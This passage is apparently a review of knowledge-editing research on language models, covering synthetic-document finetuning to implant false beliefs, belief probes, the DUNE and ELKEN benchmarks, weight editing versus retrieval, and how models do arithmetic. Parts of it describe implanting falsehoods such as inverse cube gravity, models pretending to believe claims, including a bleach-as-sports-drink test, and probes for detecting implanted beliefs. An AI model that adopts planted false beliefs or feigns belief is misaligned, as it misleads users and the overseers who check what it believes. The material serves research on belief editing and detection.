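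AlphaEdit's result needs careful interpretation because these claims are stories rather than single facts, and the method could take them only as a series of short statements. The model could not connect statements that kept too little context, but if a statement kept too much, the internal vector that AlphaEdit edits no longer represented the subject alone. Writing more versions of each statement didn't help. This failure doesn't contradict AlphaEdit's high score on CounterFact, where every edit is a single triple.

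Prompting did much worse once the model was pushed to question the claim. One test began with a system prompt saying "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense. The model trained on documents about the Kansas vote still reported that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted model correctly said that voters had defeated it. In other tests the model had to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, or defend its answer over four turns against Claude. Models trained on synthetic documents usually stuck to the claim in these tests, but prompted models often abandoned it.

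Extra reasoning made little difference either. For six of the claims, the team fine-tuned Qwen3 32B, a model that can reason before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between accepting and rejecting the claim during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so future models could behave differently.

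Implanted beliefs failed most often when the claim was egregious. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A claim's plausibility before training predicted success fairly well. The probability the unedited model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question accounted for roughly 60 percent of the variation between claims on most measures. Implausible claims also needed more varied text. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use a comment saying "ignore below". When the team cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 and trained for just as long, the share of answers supporting this claim fell from 80 to 50 percent.

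Evidence in the prompt weakened implanted beliefs more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, even plausible implanted beliefs weakened substantially. A false account moved the unedited model by a similar amount in the opposite direction, so the result mainly shows how strongly models respond to authoritative text. It still matters in practice because an edited model that can browse the web may find pages that contradict the edit.

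To examine internal representations, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. Such a probe takes the internal vector h at the end of a statement and calculates

P(true) = σ(w·h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. The probes usually classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. But they did so for prompted claims as well, which the model abandoned under pressure. Passing this test is therefore poor evidence of belief.

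A stricter test checks whether any direction in the model's internal space separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained each new probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes missed all five false events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it, but they could tell the less plausible claims from truths. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

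The claims about events after the cutoff were also the easiest to implant, since the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The team had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version was often that no such event had happened. Even the unedited model frequently chose the false version. High scores on these claims are therefore weaker evidence that synthetic documents can replace an existing belief than the results for events before the cutoff.

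### Believing and pretending

A model that pretends to believe a claim can give the same answers as one that does believe it. A forum post, *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, demonstrates this with a system prompt that told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model then scored 100 percent on all four belief measures from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, which Slocum and colleagues later built on. The problem can arise even without an instruction to pretend, because a model may treat a flat statement of an absurd fact as a hint to do so.

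The post proposes a test in which acting on the false claim would hurt someone. The claim is that bleach is a good sports drink, and the questions come from users who are about to drink it. A model that believed the claim should encourage them, whereas one that was only pretending should stop pretending. In the experiment, no version of the model encouraged them often. The pretending model scored highest, at 20 percent, above the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model also did badly on open questions about bleach, so the fine-tuning had probably failed, and the result is weak evidence about whether the test works.

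Slocum and colleagues got a clearer result from a similar comparison. When a wrong answer would cause harm, their fine-tuned models stuck to subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff more often than a model pretending to believe them. The pretending model also gave up the claims more readily when told to examine its own reasoning.

They then tried to train the model on false claims without making it believe them. In one version, every synthetic document opened with a notice that it was false and meant to mislead a language model. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. In another version, the model was trained on conversations in which the system prompt told it to pretend that the false claims were true. Without that prompt, the model answered truthfully. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training changed how the model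 plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. If so, learning to pretend changes the weights differently from learning to believe, even though the answers during training may look the same.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a November 2026 study that combines synthetic documents with prompting, applies similar measures to Qwen3 8B. An answer counts as belief only if it acts on the fact in the prompt without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from training, 9 percent of the original model's answers met this standard, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 other facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

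The paper also uses the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into the words they favour. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up noticeably more often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they came up no more often for a false fact than for a true one. A further round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the belief rate again. The paper acknowledges that training a model on a measure of belief makes that measure less trustworthy.

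Implanting a belief deeply may harm the model in other ways. In the forum post on false facts, the probe's average gap between plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 for the untouched 8B model and between 0.67 and 0.78 after fine-tuning on false claims. Training on travel-booking dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause. The 2026 paper found that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, while the prompt-based method preserved most of that ability. General knowledge and reasoning tests did not detect the damage, and a locality test limited to neighbouring facts could miss it too.

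### Whether a model has one belief to edit

All these tests assume that a model has something like a belief to change. Hase and colleagues discuss two reasons to doubt this. A language model learns from text by millions of authors, and on one view it simulates whichever author or speaker the prompt suggests. Beliefs would then belong to the simulated speakers, and a short edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" would not specify whose belief to change. On another view, a model is more like a database. A database does not aim to be consistent, so the developers are responsible for any contradictions after an edit.

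Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a model has beliefs depends on how it learned. An internal state can carry information without being a belief, just as tracks in snow carry information about wildlife. To be a belief, they argue, a state must have truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not. A model trained only to predict text has no such standard, even if it builds an accurate picture of the world, because a false picture that predicted the text better would serve its purpose better. Many developers then train their models with human ratings, and raters often reward true answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this can make truth part of what the internal states are for, and so turn them into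 beliefs.

One weakness of this answer is that raters reward what seems true to them, along with helpfulness and style. Hase and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how far such training overrides the tendency to imitate text. The argument also raises a problem for their own Bayesian test, even though the two papers share four authors. The 83-million-parameter model learned only to predict text, and up to four in ten of its basic training sentences about a fact were deliberately wrong. By the standard of Hofweber and colleagues, it probably had no beliefs, so norms of rational revision would not apply to it. Calling the model irrational would be a mistake, though the 1 percent result still describes how narrowly the edit worked.

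Slocum and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by measuring what a model does. Their results don't fully fit either sceptical view. Claims implanted through synthetic documents in English carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and plausible ones survived debate and warnings, whereas a model that only simulated speakers should hold a claim in some settings and drop it in others. The experiment with pretence supports the simulator view better, since what the model learned in a role did not affect its usual answers. The forum post on pretending describes models as having "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies", which is probably the safest summary of this evidence.

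*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that checking whether an implanted belief took hold is essentially the same task as checking whether any model has a given belief. Better training documents therefore can't replace a good test of belief. The paper also suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on its content and less on how the model acquired it.

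In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) address the dispute by inferring a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and checking how well it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. The predictions are accurate enough for belief to be a useful description of highly capable models, and they generally improve with capability. The same test could apply to a single edit. The model that used inverse cube gravity in its calculations but rejected it in a critique would fail, because no single degree of belief predicts both answers.

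## Adding new information

When Leo XIV became pope, an edit to an out-of-date model had to replace its existing answer to who the pope was. The pig-heart transplant of January 2022 is simpler to add in one respect, because a model trained before then has no competing answer. In another respect, adding news is harder than correcting a single fact, because an event usually involves several people and places and can change the answers to questions that reports of it don't cover.

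### DUNE's events of 2022

DUNE's 200 news edits cover world events of 2022 and events in Turkey, South Africa, Bolivia, Norway, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. For each edit, Akyürek and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a quiz question that "directly tests for this current information". The 1,000 questions cover dates, places, names and implications, and each has four options. One edit is about Abdalla Hamdok's resignation as Sudan's prime minister on 2 January 2022 amid deadly protests. The question is about what happened to the country's political leadership on that date, and the wrong options include a new constitution and the return of Omar al-Bashir.

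The table shows the percentage of correct answers in 2023.

| Condition | Flan-T5-XXL | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 37.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 | 61.4 | 68.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.2 | 38.6 | – | – | – |
| Retrieval by embeddings | 47.5 | 49.9 | 48.7 | 33.3 | 67.0 |
| SERAC | 39.2 | 40.2 | 53.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Retrieval by BM25 | 96.2 | 88.6 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
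| Gold edit in context | 98.5 | 90.2 | 99.4 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

GPT-4 scored 61.4 percent before editing, which is surprisingly high for events it had probably never read about, since random guessing would score 25 percent. Some questions are easy to guess. A model that knows anything about transplant research will choose the pig over the cow, the sheep and the chimpanzee when asked which animal supplied the transplanted heart.

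BM25 brought GPT-4 to within three points of its score with the gold edit in context, so the search nearly always found a useful edit. BM25 matches words and gives rare ones more weight. The question about Hamdok contains "Sudan" and the exact date, and few of DUNE's 951 edits can match both. The correct option repeats the edit almost word for word, so a model with the edit in its prompt needs little reasoning to choose it. GPT-4 had the description when it wrote each question, which made this overlap likely. If a user asked "Who runs the government in Khartoum?", the question would share no distinctive word with the same edit, and BM25 would probably miss it.

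Retrieval by embeddings did much worse, cutting GPT-4's score to 33.3 percent. The prompt included an instruction to answer "based on this information", so an edit about a different event could turn a good guess into a wrong answer. SERAC changed the scores very little. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that its scope classifier, which they had trained on events from 2021, did not recognise questions about 2022. BM25 also has a drawback, since it supplies an edit for every question, and it generally lowered accuracy on the locality queries.

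Fine-tuning lowered Flan-T5-XXL's score from 37.4 to 32.2 percent but raised the smallest Flan-T5 model's score from 28.5 to 36.9 percent. The training text described each event only once and mixed these descriptions with all of DUNE's sums, principles and warnings about bias, so the drop is weak evidence against training as a way to add news. Xiong and colleagues later showed how much the result of fine-tuning depends on the set-up.

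### When one event changes many answers

DUNE's questions mostly stay close to what the edit states. In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look at what follows from an event. In their main example, an invented one, Lionel Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. His club changes, and his league becomes Serie A. Inter Miami loses its captain, and because the event description names no successor, the right answer to "Who is the captain of Inter Miami?" becomes "unknown". Inter Milan will probably sell more tickets. If an editing method accepts only triples, someone has to work out all these changes before making the edit.

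Their benchmark, ELKEN, has 1,515 invented events. For 841 of them, the team wrote templates such as "[Player A] transferred to [Club B]", covering 16 types of event. Three annotators marked which of 81 Wikidata relations each type of event would change, and software filled the templates with well-known names. ELKEN also has 10,150 questions about future trends, such as ticket sales. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, and annotators checked those in the test set.

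With the gold edit in context, GPT-4 answered 73.5 percent of the factual questions correctly. It answered every factual question about an event correctly for only 39.0 percent of events. These scores are far below its 98.1 percent on DUNE, partly because ELKEN's factual questions have no answer options. The consequences were also clearly harder to infer. GPT-4 scored 79.9 percent when the answer was a name and 63.6 percent when it was "unknown". It scored 62.0 percent on questions that needed background knowledge, such as which league Inter Milan plays in. It could supply 95.7 percent of that knowledge when asked for it directly, so it sometimes failed to connect the edit with background it already had.

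Putting the edit in the prompt also changed answers that should have stayed the same. GPT-4 kept its earlier answer to only 56.9 percent of unrelated factual questions about the people and organisations in the event. SERAC kept 80.6 percent of these answers unchanged but got only 31.4 percent of the in-scope questions right. Peng and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT, which they considered unsuitable for events.

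### Weight editing against retrieval over a long series

Ren and colleagues included those methods in a comparison that covers edits to single facts and events, and includes models trained to reason. The models answered in free text, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. Its judgments matched those of human checkers in 96 percent of 250 cases. The retrieval baseline, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), stores edits as text, searches for those closest to the question, filters the results and puts what remains in the prompt.

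The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B after sequential editing with the full zsRE set, more than 1,000 edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 10.3 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
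| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 46.4 | 16.0 |

SCR scores highest on every measure, and its advantage is largest on portability. The zeros for ROME, MEMIT and MEND mean that these models lost the edits and could no longer answer unrelated questions. Reliability at earlier points in the series shows when each method failed.

| Number of edits | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
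|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| WISE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

ROME worked for about ten edits and MEMIT for several hundred. WISE failed from the first edit, so the length of the series can't explain its failure. It did somewhat better on other models, and its settings may not have suited this one. AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings. When Ren and colleagues changed the strength of the term that keeps its weight changes small, its reliability after the full series rose from 37.2 to 66.7 percent. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit scored close to zero at both strengths.

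A further experiment combined each editor with SCR, so that the edited model also had the retrieved facts in its prompt. After 100 ROME edits the combination still scored zero, which suggests that the model could no longer use a fact in its prompt. MEMIT with SCR scored 94 percent after 100 edits and zero after 500. The zero conflicts with MEMIT's 71 percent at 500 edits in the table above, so it is unclear exactly when MEMIT fails. AlphaEdit with SCR scored 81.9 percent over the full series, slightly less than SCR alone.

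The locality scores need careful interpretation, because the judge compared answers with the correct ones and the unedited model gave the correct answer only 14 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore also compared answers word for word with those the model gave before editing. After a series of edits, GRACE left 100 percent of answers unchanged, WISE 67.2 percent, SCR 46.0 percent and AlphaEdit 1.3 percent. Some of these changes are harmless rewording, but a method that alters more than half the answers to unrelated questions does not leave the model's behaviour alone. SCR did worse here than GRACE and WISE, which it easily beat on other measures.

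Ren and colleagues tested event edits with ELKEN's factual questions. They used GPT-4o to split each event into triples for the methods that edit weights, and gave SCR the original text. After the full series of edits, Llama 3.1 8B with SCR correctly answered 53.0 percent of the questions about what an event had changed. It answered 14.2 percent with AlphaEdit, none with ROME and 7.1 percent without any editing. The series of edits only partly explains the low scores, since AlphaEdit reached just 14.6 percent and ROME 17.4 percent after a single event.

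Ren and colleagues attribute these low scores to the weight editors' limited ability to capture how the parts of an event relate to each other. The conversion may also partly explain the scores. GPT-4o had instructions to extract complete, standalone facts from the text, so it may have missed unstated consequences, such as Inter Miami's captain now being unknown after Messi's transfer. The comparison tested the standard weight editors on news but left out UnKE and AnyEdit, which accept longer text.

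### Models that reason before they answer

A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to depart from an edit. Ren and colleagues repeated the zsRE test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. After sequential editing, reliability was 90 percent with SCR, 46 percent with AlphaEdit, 38 percent with GRACE, 2 percent with WISE and 1 percent with ROME.

In one case, an edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert, a Frankish king, as the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then wrote "Wait, no", and eventually settled on Clovis I, another Frankish king. Ren and colleagues describe this as a conflict with older knowledge, but the model didn't return to Oedipus. The edit seems to have led the model to associate Eteocles with the Franks without establishing Dagobert as his father.

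The team also checked whether the edited models could still do mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematical problems.

| Method | Before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |

AlphaEdit's result is the best evidence in the study for weight editing. It shows that 100 changes to a model's weights need not damage its reasoning, and the average score on three broader tests of science and general knowledge fell by less than two points. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that weight-editing methods "consistently damage core LLM capabilities".

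### Why a small weight change might spread

Ren and colleagues trace the damage to the geometry of a model's internal vectors. Suppose a layer produces vectors for n pieces of text. After subtracting their average, one can find the independent directions in which they vary. Along direction k, a number called the singular value, σₖ, measures how much they vary, and the typical size of a vector's component is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts a vector by cₖ along that direction, the relative change is

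Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

When Rₖ is 1, the shift is as large as the layer's normal signal in that direction. A shift that is negligible in a direction where the signal is strong can therefore be very large relative to the signal in a direction where it is weak.

In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, measured on 100,000 texts, the largest singular value is about 4,922 and the smallest about 0.0000385. The square root of 100,000 is about 316. If an edit shifts a vector by 0.01 along both directions, then

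R (strongest) = 316 × 0.01 / 4,922 ≈ 0.0006

R (weakest) = 316 × 0.01 / 0.0000385 ≈ 82,000

Later layers take the altered vector as input, so the distortion could affect answers unrelated to the edit. If further edits change the vector in the same direction, their effects add up, and ten such edits would raise the second figure to about 820,000.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that some directions are much weaker than others, which the team's measurements on several models support. The second is that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, which seems reasonable in most of the layers they examined. The third is that the directions stay in place as edits accumulate, but this fails quickly. After one AlphaEdit edit to Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how well the ten strongest directions matched the original ones was 0.999, but for the strongest 2,000 it was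 0.003. Ren and colleagues argue that such drift makes the real damage worse than the formula's estimate. But the measure for the strongest 2,000 was back at 0.94 after the next edit, so part of the drift may be noise in directions that carry almost no signal.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a large R leads to wrong answers. In layer 30, a single edit with either ROME or AlphaEdit raised R above 1 for 4,095 of the 4,096 directions, and the average was about 200 for both methods. If that were enough to break a model, one edit with either method would break it. The average is also a poor guide to a typical direction, because the largest value, more than 800,000, accounts for nearly all of it.

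Over a series of edits, the rank correlation between R and reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Because R rises and reliability falls as edits accumulate, we would expect a strong negative correlation even if R did no harm. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that their results don't reject weight editing wholesale. The measurements show that ROME and MEMIT collapse, whether or not the theory correctly explains why.

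### Half a million updates from Wikidata

A thousand edits is still few compared with how often a large database changes. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. This benchmark, WikiBigEdit, comes in eight batches, and a program can extend it whenever a new copy of Wikidata appears.

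The batches contain both changed and added facts, and some of the facts added to Wikidata are old. For example, the questions include which continent Krasnodar is part of and who taught the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám. A model may still never have learned these facts. Before editing, the five models in the study, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, failed on 82 percent of the questions on average.

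ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits, as Ren and colleagues also found for ROME. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell back to that of the unedited model over the first 10,000 edits. Retrieval answered the original questions almost perfectly because it had stored them with their answers. It scored 78.6 percent on rewordings and 66.2 percent on versions written in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a detective. Both scores fell for older batches as the store filled up and the search returned more irrelevant entries.

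Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two updates. Suppose one update records that the podcast is named after the iPod, and another that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Which company makes the product that podcasts are named after?" doesn't mention the iPod, so the search has little chance of finding the second fact. The search found both facts in only 10 percent of cases, and even then the models did little better than with one. Many portability questions need only one edited fact, for instance under another name, so SCR's 46.4 percent on portability doesn't conflict much with this result. A system that read the first result and then searched again might do better than the single search that Thede and colleagues tested.

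The most interesting result for weight editing came from ordinary training, when Thede and colleagues used LoRA fine-tuning on successive batches of updates. This worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then fell to the level of the unedited model or below. A second version, which blended LoRA's newly trained matrices with the earlier ones after each batch, learned more slowly at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and forgot very little. Training on later batches sometimes even improved answers about earlier ones. The blended version remained well behind retrieval on the updated facts, but it was the best of the methods that don't slow down a model's answers.

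### What retrieval costs

That time matters because retrieval adds work to every question, including those unrelated to any edit. Ren and colleagues timed both methods on Llama 3.1 8B. With 1,000 stored edits, SCR took 1.75 seconds per question, compared with 0.83 seconds for a model edited with AlphaEdit. Adding an edit to SCR's store took practically no time, while AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds per edit. Enlarging the store had little effect on SCR's speed or memory use, since with 100 edits it took 1.67 seconds per question and used almost the same amount of memory.

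These figures give a rough break-even point. A thousand AlphaEdit edits take 14,070 seconds, or nearly four hours. SCR costs an extra 0.92 seconds per question, so it uses up the same amount of time after

14,070 / 0.92 ≈ 15,300 questions

A small organisation with an internal assistant might take months to reach that number, while a popular service would pass it within minutes. The calculation covers only computing time, for answers of at most 50 tokens. It does not account for differences in answer quality, although AlphaEdit scored 74 percent on reliability at this point and SCR scored 85 percent.

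Changing the weights therefore makes the most sense for a large, settled body of facts that users ask about constantly. At that scale, the evidence for blended LoRA training is currently better than the evidence for ROME or MEMIT. Retrieval suits recent news better, because an edit takes effect at once and a developer can delete it when a later report corrects it. A developer can also use both, answering from stored text in the first weeks after an event and then including the event in the model's next round of training.

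## Correcting arithmetic and supplying scientific principles

A model could calculate that 54 × 76 = 4,104, but it could not work out that a pig-heart transplant had taken place. The equation is one result of a general procedure, so a successful edit may give the model only that one answer. A scientific principle is general, so a successful edit should also let the model answer new questions that depend on it.

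### Sums as word problems

For DUNE's arithmetic edits, Akyürek and colleagues wanted sums that are simple to understand but hard to calculate, such as (23 × 97) + 701 = 2,932. They gave GPT-4 each equation with the instruction "Write a word problem that models this" and kept only the problems that GPT-4 then solved correctly in a separate check.

The test prompt included the instruction "provide only a number", so the models could not write out their working. This may be why GPT-4 got a tenth of the problems wrong, although it had solved them during the check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

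| Condition | Flan-T5-XXL | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 8.6 | 43.0 | 87.8 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.6 | 43.0 | – | – | – |
| Retrieval by embeddings | 12.5 | 32.7 | 78.5 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| Retrieval by BM25 | 13.5 | 42.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 83.1 |
| SERAC | 43.9 | 59.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| Gold edit in context | 95.5 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 99.4 |

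Flan-T5-XXL's rise from 8.6 to 95.5 percent is the largest improvement in DUNE's results, but it isn't evidence of better arithmetic, because the equation in the prompt contains the answer. The model only has to copy the number after the equals sign, which it could do without using the problem. The smallest Flan-T5 model mostly failed even at copying, scoring 5.7 percent with the gold edit.

If Jasmine, the shop owner in DUNE's T-shirt problem, ordered 77 dozen shirts instead of 76, the right answer would be 4,158. The edit would help a model only if it added 54 to 4,104. DUNE has no edit queries about nearby calculations like this one, so a high score doesn't show whether a model has learned something about multiplication or is just copying the answer from the edit.

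Correcting multiplication one problem at a time would also take many edits, because there are 4,095 different pairs of two-digit numbers and 405,450 pairs of three-digit numbers. The school method covers all of them with the times tables and a rule for carrying. Each step involves only two digits and a carry, as *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) points out.

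### Finding the right equation

The scores allow a rough estimate of how often each method found the right equation. Suppose the right equation lifts Flan-T5-XXL to 95.5 percent and any other leaves it at 8.6 percent. A method that finds the right equation for a share r of the problems should then score

8.6 + r × (95.5 − 8.6)

BM25's score of 13.5 gives an r of about 0.06, and SERAC's 43.9 gives about 0.41. The scores of the next smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, give almost the same values. The estimate is less accurate for GPT-4. It predicts a gain of about 2.5 points from SERAC, but GPT-4 gained nothing.

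BM25 does badly here because the T-shirt problem shares only "54" and "76" with its equation and also shares words with unrelated edits. For example, "clothing" appears both in the problem, where Jasmine runs a "small clothing store", and in one of DUNE's warnings about bias, which concerns "modest clothing preferences among Muslim women".

Two matching numbers should still weigh heavily in the search, so details of how it was implemented may have worsened the results. For example, if the software splits text only at spaces, "$54" doesn't match "54". Akyürek and colleagues also placed up to 16 retrieved edits in Flan-T5-XXL's prompt. Accuracy with BM25 kept rising as they added edits, though by smaller amounts, which suggests that the right equation was often among the results but not at the top.

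SERAC's scope classifier had an advantage because DUNE's training set includes 188 other equations paired with 564 word problems. A search that first rewrote each problem as an equation would probably do even better. But a model that can turn the T-shirt problem into "54 × 76" can send that to a calculator, so it doesn't need the stored edit.

### Whether a model stores a single sum

Weight editing assumes that the model contains something specific to change. For a fact such as a country's capital, an editor can try to change what one layer produces for the country's name. Research on how models calculate suggests that most sums have no separate entry to change in this way.

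Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons, the individual units in a model's feed-forward parts, in each of the later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they usually make it the top answer. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

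The team tested the explanation by switching off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, while accuracy on other sums fell less. They also compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. This evidence suggests that a wrong sum comes from many weak contributions rather than a single wrong entry that could be corrected.

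Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three similar models but describe the process differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number by its size and its position on several circles, which together form a kind of helix. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a / T. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles, as the table shows for 36 + 59.

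| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle, less full turns | What the angle indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd. |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5. |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5. |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95. |

In GPT-J, attention moves the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and later layers turn the result into an answer. The helix explained addition well but fitted multiplication by 1.5 less well, so models may rely on something else for products. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also found periodic features of this kind. According to that paper, feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work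 out properties such as whether it is even.

Anthropic's researchers traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the result in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. One path in the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, so a model can state a general procedure correctly while using a different method.

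The second path does contain something like a stored fact, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but many calculations share it. Of the 10,000 sums that add two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 combine these endings. The feature was also active in tables, astronomical measurements and academic references. In one case, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Altering this feature to correct one sum would therefore change many other answers, including some that don't look like arithmetic.

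A model seems to use the same neurons for a word problem as for a bare equation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems. The models had to predict the result directly, without running the code. The table shows the percentage of multiplications they got right, out of 2,520 pairs of numbers with products below 1,000.

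| Model | Equation | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

For at least 31 percent of the pairs, then, Llama 3 8B got the product right in code but wrong in a word problem. The model could already calculate these products, so an edit that supplied them would address the wrong fault. Naganna and colleagues also copied the activity of the shared neurons from a successful run into a failed run in another format, which corrected 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. The copied activity came from late layers and may have contained the answer, so this result is weaker evidence about what went wrong earlier in the calculation.

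These studies don't agree on one explanation, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account as an open problem. The studies also deal mostly with answers that fit in one token, whereas Llama 3 needs more than one for 4,104. But if the model uses either the heuristics or the helix, it is unlikely to store a separate record of 54 × 76. A weight editor might still force the model to complete "54 × 76 =" with 4,104, but this would add an exception without improving the calculation.

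Correcting the calculation seems to require training on the procedure. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that standard training did not lead models to connect the distant digits that long multiplication depends on, but a different training method did. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on four-digit multiplication in a suitable number format developed an explicit internal representation of the carry. Such a model has learned something closer to a general rule.

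### Principles from school exams

DUNE's science edits are principles derived from ARC exam questions. In the example that Akyürek and colleagues gave GPT-4, George wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and the right answer is that dry palms produce the most heat. The principle is that rubbing creates heat through friction and that liquid reduces friction.

The principles vary in how much reasoning they require from the model. In the question about Siberian tigers, the wrong options include the remaining females mating with each other and finding males of another species. The model has to recognise Siberian tigers as tigers, but the edit already gives the outcome. Another edit supplies the fact that the Earth rotates once every 24 hours, and the model is then asked how many times the Earth rotates in a day. A model can answer this with hardly any reasoning, so a correct answer is little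 evidence that it can apply a principle.

| Condition | Flan-T5-XXL | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 79.8 | 55.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 84.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.2 | 54.4 | – | – | – |
| Retrieval by embeddings | 80.3 | 50.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 83.5 |
| SERAC | 80.2 | 55.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 85.3 |
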